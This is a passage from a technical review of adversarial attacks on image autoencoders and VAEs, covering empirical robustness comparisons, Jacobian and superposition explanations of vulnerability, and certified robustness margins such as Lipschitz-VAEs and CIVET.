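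An attacker who can't see the classifier can also try to match the target's latent representation completely. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes such an attack, with a fixed budget and a hidden classifier in place of the decoder. If the match is close enough, any classifier built on the encoder should classify the distorted image and the target alike.

### Whether better autoencoders resist better

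Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that autoencoders with better reconstructions also resist attacks better. They contrasted this with classifiers, where the best models are not necessarily harder to fool. If they are right, improving an autoencoder's reconstructions would also make it somewhat more robust.

There is little evidence for this. The team adjusted each model until its ordinary reconstructions looked good, rather than deliberately varying their quality. Among the DRAW models, the suggestion fits only those with attention. Switching from fully connected to convolutional layers raised the AUDDC for the output attack from 35 to 56 on MNIST, but lowered it from 27 to 24 on CelebA.

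The relation between reconstruction quality and robustness also can't hold across all models, since a VAE with a collapsed code reconstructs nothing yet resists every attack. (The AUDDC isn't defined for such a model, because the original and the target have the same reconstruction and the formula divides by zero.) At the other extreme, a model that reconstructed every input perfectly would reconstruct a distorted 7 as a distorted 7. The attacker could then do no better than fade one picture into the other, and the model would score about 50, well above the 25 to 33 of the ordinary VAEs. Quality may help in this sense, but only if the model reconstructs distorted pictures well, and researchers usually measure quality on clean ones.

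The other half of the contrast has held up better. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network with the highest accuracy on ordinary photographs scored 76.1% on them and averaged 34.5% under attack, while another scored 74.6% and averaged 40.5%.

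### Stable codes and stable labels

Researchers now often measure how far an attack moves a pretrained encoder's representation, where they once checked only the labels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, proposed several such measures and tested them on seven ResNet50 encoders. One was trained with labels and the other six without, mostly by comparing altered versions of the same photograph. None of the six reconstructed pixels.

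If a targeted latent attack turns photograph $x$ into $\hat x$ to match the code $f(t)$ of photograph $t$, the share of the original distance between the codes that remains is

$$\frac{\|f(\hat x)-f(t)\|}{\|f(x)-f(t)\|},$$

which is close to what the vertical axis of a distortion-distortion graph shows. A second measure, the overlap risk, uses two attacks, one that moves $x$ towards $t$ and one that moves $t$ towards $x$. The codes overlap if the altered $t$ ends up closer to the code of $x$ than the altered $x$ does. The table gives both measures after 50 steps, when no pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column comes from a separate test in which the attacker matched the code of a cat to that of a dog, or the reverse, and tried to fool a simple classifier that used the encoder.

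| Encoder | Distance remaining | Overlap risk | Classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet50 | 27% | 92% | 90% |
| AMDIM | 44% | 34% | 91% |
| PixPro | 38% | 40% | 87% |
| SimCLR | 36% | 46% | 89% |
| SimSiam | 28% | 41% | 81% |
| MoCo with altered negatives | 22% | 93% | 86% |
| MoCo v2 | 21% | 92% | 76% |

The supervised network's code was fairly easy to steer, but not the easiest. Training without labels didn't guarantee a more robust code, and all seven encoders did equally badly in untargeted attacks of 50 steps. The typical attack moved a photograph's code further from its original position than the distance between the codes in 99.9% of random pairs of photographs.

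The order of AMDIM and MoCo v2 nearly reverses between the first and last columns. AMDIM's code was the hardest to steer, but the classifier on top of it was the easiest to fool, and the opposite was true of MoCo v2. After only three steps AMDIM still did better on both counts, so the reversal depends on how long the attacker searches. It may occur because a cat-or-dog classifier uses only a small part of a long code, so an attacker can change that part completely while most of the distance between the two codes remains. The two tests also used different photographs, which may account for some of the difference.

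Ismalej and colleagues found another disagreement of this kind. They trained 48 small classifiers on MNIST. For 45 of them, they applied one of three single-step attacks to every training image. They measured both accuracy under attack and how far each attack shifted the representation in the second-to-last layer. To measure the shift, they mapped that layer to three dimensions and divided the average shift by the median distance between two clean images.

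One attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Another, labelled $\ell_\infty$, keeps the proportions of the gradient, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full budget. At the largest budget, each network was tested against the attack it had trained against. The FGSM-trained networks lost 33 percentage points of accuracy, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks lost 17, and a third group, trained with an $\ell_2$ attack, lost 40. The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks therefore looked the most robust by accuracy, but their representations shifted the most when averaged over all three attacks, by 0.23 of the median distance. The representations of the FGSM-trained networks shifted the least.

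Much of this reversal comes from unequal tests. With the same nominal budget of 0.125 per pixel, the average FGSM distortion had a length of 2.63 and the average $\ell_\infty$ distortion only 0.64. When every network faced FGSM, the two measures agreed on the order:

| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Shift of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86 points | 0.41 |
| Trained with $\ell_\infty$ attack | 72 points | 0.30 |
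| Trained with FGSM | 33 points | 0.21 |

The two measures still differ, but only in the size of the benefit. Compared with no defence, training with the $\ell_\infty$ attack removed about 16% of the accuracy loss but 28% of the shift. The experiment used small classifiers on an easy dataset and included no autoencoders. It is still relevant to the claim by Tabacof and colleagues, because comparing a reconstruction under one attack with a label under another has the same weakness.

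### Encoders that learned by rebuilding pixels

To test whether reconstruction itself makes an encoder more robust, researchers would have to train two encoders of the same design, one with labels and one by reconstruction, and attack both with the same budget. Few studies have made a comparison close to this. Çağatan and colleagues compared a supervised network with seven that had learned without labels, but none had learned by reconstruction. Most of the seven were more robust than the supervised network with the encoder frozen and only a simple classifier trained on top. The advantage shrank considerably after fine-tuning, which retrains the encoder on the new task.

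The closest match is an experiment in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A masked autoencoder (MAE) sees part of a photograph, typically a quarter of its patches, and learns to fill in the pixels of the rest. The experiment compared an MAE with a supervised network and three other pretrained networks, all with the same transformer architecture. The pretrained networks were fine-tuned on ImageNet labels before being attacked. The figures below are the percentages of images each network labelled correctly when an attack could change each pixel by at most half a brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255. PGD is an attack that takes many small steps, and AutoAttack is a standard battery of strong attacks.

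| Training before the attack | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 |
| MoCo v3 (compares altered photographs) | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 |
| BEiT (predicts tokens for hidden patches) | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| PeCo (predicts tokens for hidden patches) | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 |
| MAE (predicts pixels of hidden patches) | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 |

The MAE was slightly more accurate than the supervised network on ordinary photographs but clearly less robust under attack. This conflicts with an older claim in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020), which reports that autoencoders are inherently robust to adversarial attacks and suggests that they rely on features that are hard to attack.

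Huang and colleagues attributed the MAE's weakness to its being trained to predict exact pixels. BEiT and PeCo also fill in hidden patches, but they predict tokens, which are entries in a fixed list that summarise what a patch contains. Predicting exact pixels requires a network to keep track of fine texture, where most adversarial distortion occurs. When the researchers filtered the fine detail out of photographs, the MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks. They also trained an MAE with an extra penalty for reconstructions whose features, as computed by another network, differed from those of the original. At a budget of one brightness level, this raised its accuracy under PGD from 1.9% to 9.3%, about the same as the supervised network's 8.8%. The second experiment is better evidence because it changes what the network has to reconstruct but keeps the architecture the same.

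This result can't be applied directly to the autoencoders in the earlier experiments, because an MAE doesn't compress its input into a short code. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with nothing hidden, its encoder outputs 768 numbers for each of 196 patches, exactly as many numbers as the photograph contains. The encoder had also been fine-tuned before the attack, and Huang and colleagues measured the attack's effect on labels rather than reconstructions. They found that the MAE's features deviated more than those of the other two patch-filling networks only in the last three layers, probably, they thought, because fine-tuning changes those layers most. The weakness may therefore come partly from fine-tuning, and not only from what the encoder learned by reconstruction.

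Other studies of such encoders lack either an adversarial attack or a matching supervised network. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, found that a fine-tuned MAE kept its accuracy over a wide range of blurring and masking, but did not test adversarial attacks. Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked the representation of an MAE, but compared this large transformer with only one supervised network, a ResNet50, so any difference could come from the architecture.

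Training an encoder to predict representations instead of pixels doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tested four chest X-ray encoders that had learned to predict the representation of missing parts of an image. None was robust by default to realistic image corruptions or to attacks by someone without access to the model's weights. In the worst case, the similarity between an image's representations before and after the image was altered fell to 0.33, where 1 would mean the representation hadn't changed.

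## Why a small input change can move a latent code: theory and guarantees

An autoencoder can reconstruct its training data perfectly and still be very easy to attack. As an illustration, take images with only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose that $x_2$ is 0 in every training image. The encoder computes a single number,

$$z=x_1+kx_2,$$

where $k$ is a weight, and the decoder returns the image $(z,0)$. A training image $(x_1,0)$ has the code $x_1$ and comes back as $(x_1,0)$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every value of $k$. But if $k=10$, an attacker who raises $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the code, and with it the output, by 1. The same change to $x_1$ would move the output by only 0.1.

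Ordinary training by gradient descent leaves $k$ at its initial value, because $kx_2$ is zero for every training image and so the reconstruction error doesn't depend on $k$. Turning the model into a VAE with $z$ as its mean code doesn't change this. The KL term also depends only on the codes of training images, and the VAE adds noise to the code after the encoder has multiplied $x_2$ by $k$.

Noise on the input does help. Suppose the model receives each image with independent noise $n_1$ and $n_2$ of variance $s^2$ on the two pixels, and has to return the clean image. The error is then $n_1+kn_2$, and its average square is

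$$s^2(1+k^2).$$

This is smallest at $k=0$, so training now pushes $k$ towards zero. The model loses nothing by ignoring $x_2$, because $x_2$ carries no information.

Real images also do not vary along many of the directions in input space. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, and most patterns of fine speckle never occur in photographs.

### The direction that moves the code most

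In a real network, the Jacobian takes the place of $k$. This is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For a small distortion $d$,

$$\mathrm{decoder}(\mathrm{encoder}(x+d))-\mathrm{decoder}(\mathrm{encoder}(x))\approx J_{\mathrm{dec}}\,J_{\mathrm{enc}}\,d.$$

For an MNIST digit and a code of 20 numbers, $J_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a $20 \times 784$ matrix and $J_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is $784 \times 20$. The largest singular value of their product is the largest factor by which the model stretches any small distortion. In the two-pixel model, this value is $\sqrt{1+k^2}$, or about 10.05 when $k=10$, and the direction stretched most is almost parallel to the $x_2$ axis.

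The largest singular value of the encoder times that of the decoder is an upper limit on how much the autoencoder can stretch a small input change. The model reaches this limit only if the input change that the encoder stretches most moves the code in exactly the direction to which the decoder is most sensitive.

The same algebra explains why random noise is a poor attack. The code has only 20 numbers, so the encoder's Jacobian has at most 20 nonzero singular values, and a small change in the other 764 independent directions doesn't move the code. Random noise spreads over all 784 directions, so its root-mean-square effect on the code is at most $\sqrt{20/784}$, or 16%, of the effect of the best distortion of the same length. This fits Kos and colleagues' observation that random noise hardly changed their reconstructions.

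Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, used this idea to construct an attack. For a deterministic encoder, a small distortion $d$ moves the code by a squared distance of $d^{T}Gd$, where $G=J_{\mathrm{enc}}^{T}J_{\mathrm{enc}}$. They call $G$ the pullback metric because it measures distances between inputs by the distances between their codes. Among small distortions of a given length, the one that moves the code furthest points along the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the square of the largest singular value of $J_{\mathrm{enc}}$.

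In a VAE, a distortion can change the standard deviations as well as the means. Averaging over the encoder's noise gives

$$\hat G=J_\mu^{T}J_\mu+J_\sigma^{T}J_\sigma,$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the means and the standard deviations. In a second version, Khan and Storkey put $J_{\mathrm{dec}}^{T}J_{\mathrm{dec}}$ in the middle of each product, so that the matrix measures movement of the reconstruction instead of the code.

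They computed the top eigenvector for images from MNIST, CelebA and Fashion-MNIST, and took a single step along it. This step, with no further search, changed the reconstructions a great deal, and a longer step did more damage. They attribute this to empty regions in the latent space, which remain because VAE training never quite makes the codes fill the prior. If an attacker pushes a code into one of these regions, the decoder has not been trained to handle it.

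Khan and Storkey also trained 50 β-VAEs on each of the two smaller datasets, with β between 0.01 and 10. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and spoiling the reconstruction required a larger step size. The increase in step size may exaggerate the benefit of raising β. They define the attacked image as $x+\delta\lambda\eta$, where $\delta$ is the step size, $\eta$ the eigenvector and $\lambda$ its eigenvalue. If their code follows this formula, the same step size distorts the input less for a model with smaller eigenvalues, so the attack was weaker on the high-β models.

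They also used an entropy to measure how unevenly the eigenvalues are spread, and took a high value as a sign of unevenness. But for eigenvalues that add up to 1, the entropy is highest when they are all equal, so the score is hard to interpret. The fall in the largest eigenvalue is clearer evidence.

All of this describes an untargeted attack with very small distortions. The successful targeted attacks on MNIST used distortions about 3 units long, and over such a distance the Jacobian can change completely. (Singular values close to zero cause a separate problem, because they can weaken an attacker's search without making the model any more robust.)

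### Codes that hold more features than they have room for

In the two-pixel model the encoder could ignore the dangerous direction for free. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a case where it can't. Their toy autoencoders receive 100 features and squeeze them into 20 hidden units:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b).$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If most features are zero in any one input, the model can store more than 20 of them by giving them overlapping directions in the hidden layer, which is called superposition. Each active feature then leaks slightly into the others. A negative bias $b$ and the ReLU remove a few small leaks, but an attacker can slightly activate many features whose leaks add up in one place.

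Gorton and Lewis measured superposition as features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights in $W$ divided by the number of hidden units. Before the ReLU, the model multiplies its input by $W^{T}W$ and adds biases, so its Jacobian at that point is $W^{T}W$. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to the sum of the squared weights, and at most 20 of them, one per hidden unit, are above zero, so the largest is at least as big as the features per dimension. A model that stored all 100 features at full strength would therefore stretch some distortion by a factor of at least 5. The ReLU can reduce this by switching some outputs off.

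Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data of different sparsity and attacked each with distortions a tenth as long as the average input, chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared a hidden direction with opposite signs. They did not explain the dip, but it may occur because one feature pushes its partner below zero, where the ReLU removes the error.

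Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, so this result alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. In a second experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models were less vulnerable and held fewer features per dimension. Some were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

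In these models, making the encoder more robust makes its reconstructions worse. Every feature that leaks into another also occurs in the data, so the encoder can't ignore it without reconstructing it worse. An image encoder with a short code probably has some input directions that it could ignore without harming reconstruction and others that it needs. The toy experiments can't show how common each kind is in a VAE trained on images.

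### What robustness means when every output moves

A mathematical guarantee has to cover every distortion up to some size, including those that no attack has found. For classifiers, one standard route uses the Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between any two inputs. If the top logit leads every other logit by at least $g$, no distortion shorter than

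$$\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,K}$$

can change the label, a condition that *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives in an equivalent form. With a lead of 6 and $K=2$, the label is safe up to a distortion of 2.1. Once the constant is known, the guarantee costs only one run of the network, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) presents as the main attraction of the method.

A VAE has no such safe radius, because its reconstruction varies from draw to draw and shifts at least slightly with almost any change to the input. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts et al., 2021) therefore defines a VAE as robust to a distortion if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to land within a tolerance $r$ of the original.

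Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, replaced "more likely than not" with an adjustable probability $\epsilon$. A model $f$ is $(r,\epsilon)$-robust to a distortion $d$ at the input $x$ if

$$P\big[\|f(x+d)-f(x)\|_2\le r\big]>\epsilon.$$

The $(r,\epsilon)$-robustness margin at $x$ is a distance $R$ such that the model passes this test for every distortion shorter than $R$. A smaller $r$ or a larger $\epsilon$ makes the test harder. (Here $\epsilon$ is a probability and not a cap on the distortion.)

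The two teams also choose different reference points. Camuto and colleagues compare the new reconstruction with the one the decoder produces from the original mean code, without noise. Barrett and colleagues compare two random reconstructions, both affected by the encoder's noise.

The usefulness of a margin depends heavily on $r$. Barrett and colleagues used $r=8$ in their main experiments on 784-pixel images. A distance of 8 allows 64 pixels to flip from black to white, enough to add or remove a whole stroke. A model can therefore pass the test even if its reconstruction has turned into a different digit.

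### A margin that comes from the encoder's noise

Camuto and colleagues found that noise in the encoder can itself provide some protection. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a reconstruction of the undistorted input falls within $r$ of the noise-free one. If $p_0$ is above one half, the margin is at least approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_0)}{\|J_\mu\|_F}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the encoder's smallest standard deviation. $\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$ is the point below which a standard Gaussian falls with probability $p_0$, so it is 0 for $p_0=0.5$ and 1.28 for $p_0=0.9$. The Frobenius norm $\|J_\mu\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the Jacobian of the mean.

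In this argument, a latent code is good if it decodes to within $r$ of the original reconstruction, and bad otherwise. Without an attack, the encoder draws a good code with probability $p_0$. Distorting the input shifts the distribution of codes. However rough the decoder is, the probability of a good code can't drop suddenly, because the shifted distribution still overlaps the old one. It drops fastest if the border between good and bad codes is flat and the distribution moves straight toward it in the direction with the least noise. Even then, the distribution has to move by $\sigma_{\min}\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$ before bad codes become as likely as good ones. Dividing this latent distance by the size of the encoder's Jacobian converts it into a distance between images.

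For the two-pixel model with $\sigma=0.1$ and $p_0=0.9$, the formula gives a margin of 0.13 when $k=0$ but only 0.013 when $k=10$. The decoder affects the margin only through $p_0$, and its Jacobian doesn't appear in the formula.

More noise raises $\sigma_{\min}$ but also scatters the reconstructions, which lowers $p_0$. With enough noise, $p_0$ falls below one half, and the model fails the test even without an attack.

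The formula gives a useful estimate but not a strict guarantee, because it assumes that the distortion changes only the encoder's mean, not its standard deviations, and it replaces the encoder with its linear approximation at $x$. With ReLU layers, this approximation is exact close to $x$, but it stays exact across the whole margin only if no unit switches on or off within that distance.

To test it, Camuto and colleagues introduced the maximum-damage attack, an untargeted output attack that solves

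$$\max_{\|d\|_2\le c}\ \big\|\mathrm{decoder}\big(\mu(x+d)+\eta\,\sigma(x+d)\big)-\mathrm{decoder}\big(\mu(x)\big)\big\|_2,$$

where $\eta$ is the encoder's random noise and $c$ the perturbation budget. To estimate a margin, they start with a budget of 10, run the attack five times, and check how many reconstructions stay within $r$. If too few do, they reduce the budget and try again. A weak attack would make the estimated margin too large.

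The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. When the attack could act through only the means or only the standard deviations, most of the damage came through the means, which supports the first simplification. Across 5 networks and 25 inputs per dataset, the estimated margins increased almost linearly with the values given by the formula and were fairly close to them. On MNIST, adding a constant of up to 1 to the encoder's standard deviations also increased the estimated margin, as the formula predicts.

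The formula suggests a reason why β-VAEs resist attacks better. Camuto and colleagues proved that the ideal encoder distribution of a β-VAE is proportional to

$$p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}.$$

A larger β weakens the image's influence on the code, which widens the encoder distribution. Suppose that, in one latent dimension, an image alone would fix the code to within a standard deviation of 0.1. Combined with the prior, this gives an encoder distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for β = 1 and 0.30 for β = 10. As β grew in their experiments, the noise increased, the Jacobian's norm fell, and the estimated margins on MNIST increased.

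Their explanation for the smaller Jacobian is less convincing. It relies on an approximation of the β-VAE loss that penalizes $\|J_\mu x\|^2$, the squared norm of the Jacobian multiplied by the image. In the two-pixel model, $J_\mu x$ equals $x_1$ for every training image, whatever $k$ is, so a larger β would not reduce $k$. The measurements show that a larger β helped in these networks, but not that it removes sensitivity to directions missing from the training data.

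*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) adds noise to the input rather than the code, so it needs no assumption about the Jacobian. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each, and searches for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The centre of that ball becomes the new output.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation $s$ per pixel and the attacker can add a distortion of length $s$. If a ball of radius $R$ around the new output contains a little more than 84% of the noisy outputs before the attack, it contains more than half of them afterwards. The smallest ball for the attacked image also contains at least half, so the two balls overlap and the centre moves by at most $2R$. In practice, Kumar and Goldstein approximate the centre, which raises the limit to $3R$, and the result holds with 99% confidence.

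This works for any model that outputs images, but the guarantee covers the new procedure, not the original autoencoder. The method also requires the autoencoder to give consistent outputs under noise much larger than the distortion. On an MNIST digit, noise with standard deviation $s$ per pixel has a typical length of $28s$, which is 28 times the length of the distortion in this example.

### A guarantee chosen before training

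Camuto and colleagues could assess a VAE only after training it. Barrett and colleagues wanted to set the guarantee in advance for every possible input, so they limited how far each part of the model can stretch distances. Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant $a$, the encoder's mean has Lipschitz constant $b$, and the standard deviations are a fixed list $\sigma$.

Without noise, a distortion of length $\|d\|$ would move the code by at most $b\|d\|$ and the reconstruction by at most $ab\|d\|$, so the reconstruction would move by at most $r$ if the distortion is no longer than $r/(ab)$.

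With noise, let $z$ be a code drawn for the original input and $z'$ a code drawn for the distorted one. The reconstructions are certain to be within $r$ of each other if $z$ and $z'$ are within $r/a$. The average squared distance between the codes satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z'-z\|^2\le b^2\|d\|^2+4\|\sigma\|^2.$$

The first term comes from the shift of the mean and the second from the two random draws. (For fixed noise, $2\|\sigma\|^2$ would be enough. Barrett and colleagues carry over the larger value from the case where the noise varies with the input.) Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. Here it gives

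$$P\Big[\|z'-z\|\ge\frac ra\Big]\le\frac{b^2\|d\|^2+4\|\sigma\|^2}{(r/a)^2}.$$

The model is allowed to fail with probability $1-\epsilon$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $1-\epsilon$ and solving for $\|d\|$ gives the guaranteed margin

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)(r/a)^2-4\|\sigma\|^2}}{b}.$$

For $r=8$, $\epsilon=0.5$, $\|\sigma\|=0.1$ and $a=b=5$, the term $(r/a)^2$ is 2.56. Half of that is 1.28, and subtracting 0.04 leaves 1.24. The square root of 1.24, divided by 5, gives a margin of 0.22. With $a=b=10$, the margin falls to 0.05. If the expression under the root is negative, the formula gives no guarantee.

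Barrett and colleagues also derive a second bound, from the tail of a chi-squared distribution, and use whichever is larger. The formula above gives the larger bound for $\epsilon=0.5$ in these examples, but the second is larger when the required probability is high. The table gives the guaranteed margins for a code of 10 numbers, with $r=8$ and $\|\sigma\|=0.1$.

| Lipschitz constants | No noise | Probability above 50% | Probability above 99% |
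|---|---|---|---|
| $a=b=5$ | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| $a=b=7$ | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| $a=b=10$ | 0.08 | 0.05 | None |

These margins are short compared with the distortions in the MNIST latent attack of Kos and colleagues, which were on average about 13 times as long as the largest margin in the 50% column. A stricter tolerance shrinks the margins further. With $r=2$ and $a=b=5$, the guarantee at 50% falls from 0.22 to 0.04.

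More noise lowers this margin but raises Camuto and colleagues' margin as long as $p_0$ stays high. The two results are compatible because both are lower bounds on the true margin and they use the noise differently. Camuto and colleagues assume nothing about the decoder, so they rely on noise to blur the border between good and bad codes. Barrett and colleagues assume that the decoder is smooth, so in their bound noise only uses up part of the tolerance. When Barrett and colleagues measured margins on MNIST at different fixed noise levels, the noise made little difference compared with the Lipschitz constants.

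### Enforcing the constants

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Barrett and colleagues used encoders and decoders with three layers each, so limiting each layer's constant to $5^{1/3}$, or about 1.71, limits the network's constant to 5. They built each layer so that it can't stretch distances, then multiplied its output by $5^{1/3}$.

A layer's weight matrix $W$ stretches no distance if all its singular values are 1. To get there, they repeatedly replace $W$ with

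$$W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^{T}W)\big),$$

a procedure known as Björck orthonormalisation. It changes a singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. They ran 3 rounds at each training step and switched to 50 towards the end.

The function between the layers matters too. A ReLU never stretches distances, but it removes part of the signal, which limits what a network with such constraints can learn. Barrett and colleagues instead used GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within each small group in ascending order. Sorting keeps all the values and leaves the vector's norm unchanged.

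In the two-pixel model, limiting the encoder to $b=5$ would allow $k$ to reach about 4.9, since $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ can't exceed 5. Only $b=1$ would force $k$ to 0. The constraint limits the damage from changes along an unused direction, but unlike training with input noise, it doesn't train the encoder to ignore that direction.

### What the experiments with Lipschitz-VAEs found

Barrett and colleagues trained Lipschitz-VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and estimated their margins with the maximum-damage attack, again with $r=8$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. Every estimated margin was larger than the guaranteed one. This is a weak test because an imperfect attack overestimates the margin, but even one estimate below the guaranteed margin would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the code.

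On MNIST, Lipschitz-VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than standard VAEs at every Lipschitz constant tested, and the margins grew as the constants fell. In one example, a latent attack steered a 7 towards a 2. For the same size of distortion, the attack had less effect on the Lipschitz-VAE with constants of 5 than on the standard VAE. The effect on both models grew as the attacker's budget increased.

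Models with larger margins reconstructed the test digits worse, as measured by log likelihood. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful, because smaller constants degraded the reconstructions too much and larger ones left the models about as robust as standard VAEs.

The guarantees are loose, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. This is partly a general problem with Lipschitz bounds, since tight constants are hard to compute and even an exact constant describes only the worst case (*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*). With $a=b=5$, the proof has to allow for stretching by a factor of 25, although a model that reconstructed every image exactly, attacked or not, would need a factor of only 1. The guarantee would be tight only if the directions that each layer stretches most lined up.

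Another part comes from the treatment of the noise. If the 10 latent dimensions share the noise equally, a direct chi-squared calculation for $a=b=5$ gives a margin of 0.28 at a probability of 99%, whereas the published bounds give 0.13. A better proof could therefore double the guarantee for the same network. But even with perfect treatment of the noise, this kind of argument can't give a margin above the noise-free value of 0.32.

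The Lipschitz constraint also scattered the codes far outside the prior, whereas a standard VAE keeps them close to it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that limiting how much the decoder's output can change with the code means that codes must be further apart to produce different images, and that training spreads them out despite the larger KL penalty. Codes drawn from the prior then often land where the decoder has had no training. The encoder distributions of different images may also overlap less, and in the extreme the latent space becomes a look-up table in which the points between codes have no meaning. Giving the KL term more weight reduced the scattering.

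All these models were small, fully connected networks that Barrett and colleagues trained on a laptop. Their results show that a VAE can have a guarantee above zero and still reconstruct digits, but they don't show how the method would perform on large photographs.

### Guarantees without fixed constants

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee et al., 2025) drops both the Lipschitz limits and the fixed noise. Its method, CIVET, starts with a training image and a limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel, which gives every pixel a range of possible values. Interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the encoder layer by layer and produces a range for each mean and standard deviation. CIVET then picks a box in the latent space that contains the sampled code with at least a chosen probability, whichever image within those limits the attacker uses.

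For example, suppose the mean in one dimension can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and the standard deviation is at most 0.1. The interval from 0.70 to 1.30 then contains at least 95% of the codes. With several dimensions, each interval has to be somewhat wider for the box they form to contain 95% of the codes.

The decoder is deterministic for a given code, so a second round of interval arithmetic can bound its worst error over the box. With at least the chosen probability, no distortion within the budget can push the reconstruction error above this bound. CIVET trains the encoder and decoder together by gradient descent to minimize the bound. In experiments on images and wireless signals, Xu and colleagues report much lower worst-case errors with only a small loss of quality on clean data.

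Interval arithmetic also gives loose bounds, because it ignores how values depend on each other. If two pixels always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only places it between −1 and 1. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, and CIVET trains the network partly to keep them small. The guarantee also applies to one input at a time, so the user has to recompute the bound for each new image, while the margin of Barrett and colleagues holds for all inputs.

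## Experiments with sturdier training and with repair at test time

Most methods for making VAEs harder to attack offer no guarantee, so the main evidence for them is that particular attacks failed. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) developed one of the first such methods in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. They argued that an attack's chance of success depends on how far a small change to the image can move the encoder distribution, and on how much a small change to the latent code can alter the reconstruction.

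### A VAE that works like a lookup table

Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder gives a picture of a 7 the mean 1.00 and a picture of a 2 the mean 1.01. If the standard deviation is 0.0001, the codes drawn for the two pictures almost never mix, and a flexible enough decoder can rebuild both perfectly. Placing similar pictures near each other then does nothing to reduce the reconstruction error, and a shift of 0.01 in the code is enough to swap the 7 for the 2. Willetts and colleagues compared such a model to a lookup table, where an entry's position is unrelated to its contents.

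With a standard deviation of 0.1, the two distributions would overlap almost completely, and training would again favour nearby codes for similar pictures.

A nearly noiseless encoder also leaves gaps in the latent space. Willetts and colleagues call the pooled encoder distributions of all the training images the aggregate posterior. When each distribution is a narrow spike, the space between the spikes contains almost no codes, so training does not constrain what the decoder does there. Khan and Storkey later attributed the success of their one-step attack to the same empty regions.

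The KL term already discourages very small standard deviations, but Willetts and colleagues took the successful attacks on ordinary VAEs as evidence that it doesn't discourage them enough. One remedy is to limit how far the networks can stretch distances, as Barrett and colleagues later did. Willetts and colleagues expected such constraints to be hard to calibrate, so they instead changed the loss to make the encoder distributions of different images overlap more. In 2022 Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues proposed a robust deterministic autoencoder as an alternative to the VAE, rather than making the codes noisier.

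### Penalising dependence between latent dimensions

A β-VAE with a large β produces overlap by pushing every encoder distribution towards the same prior, which also removes information about the image. Willetts and colleagues wanted the overlap at a lower cost, and turned to a quantity called the total correlation:

$$\mathrm{TC}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the aggregate posterior and $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of its $j$-th dimension alone. The total correlation is zero if the latent dimensions are independent.

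For example, a code might consist of two numbers, with half of the training images near (−1, −1) and the other half near (1, 1). Each number is equally likely to be near −1 or 1. If the two were independent, a quarter of the codes would be near (−1, 1) and another quarter near (1, −1), but those corners are empty. The total correlation is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Training can lower it by moving some images into the empty corners or by adding noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the two clusters overlap and the total correlation drops to about 0.17 nats.

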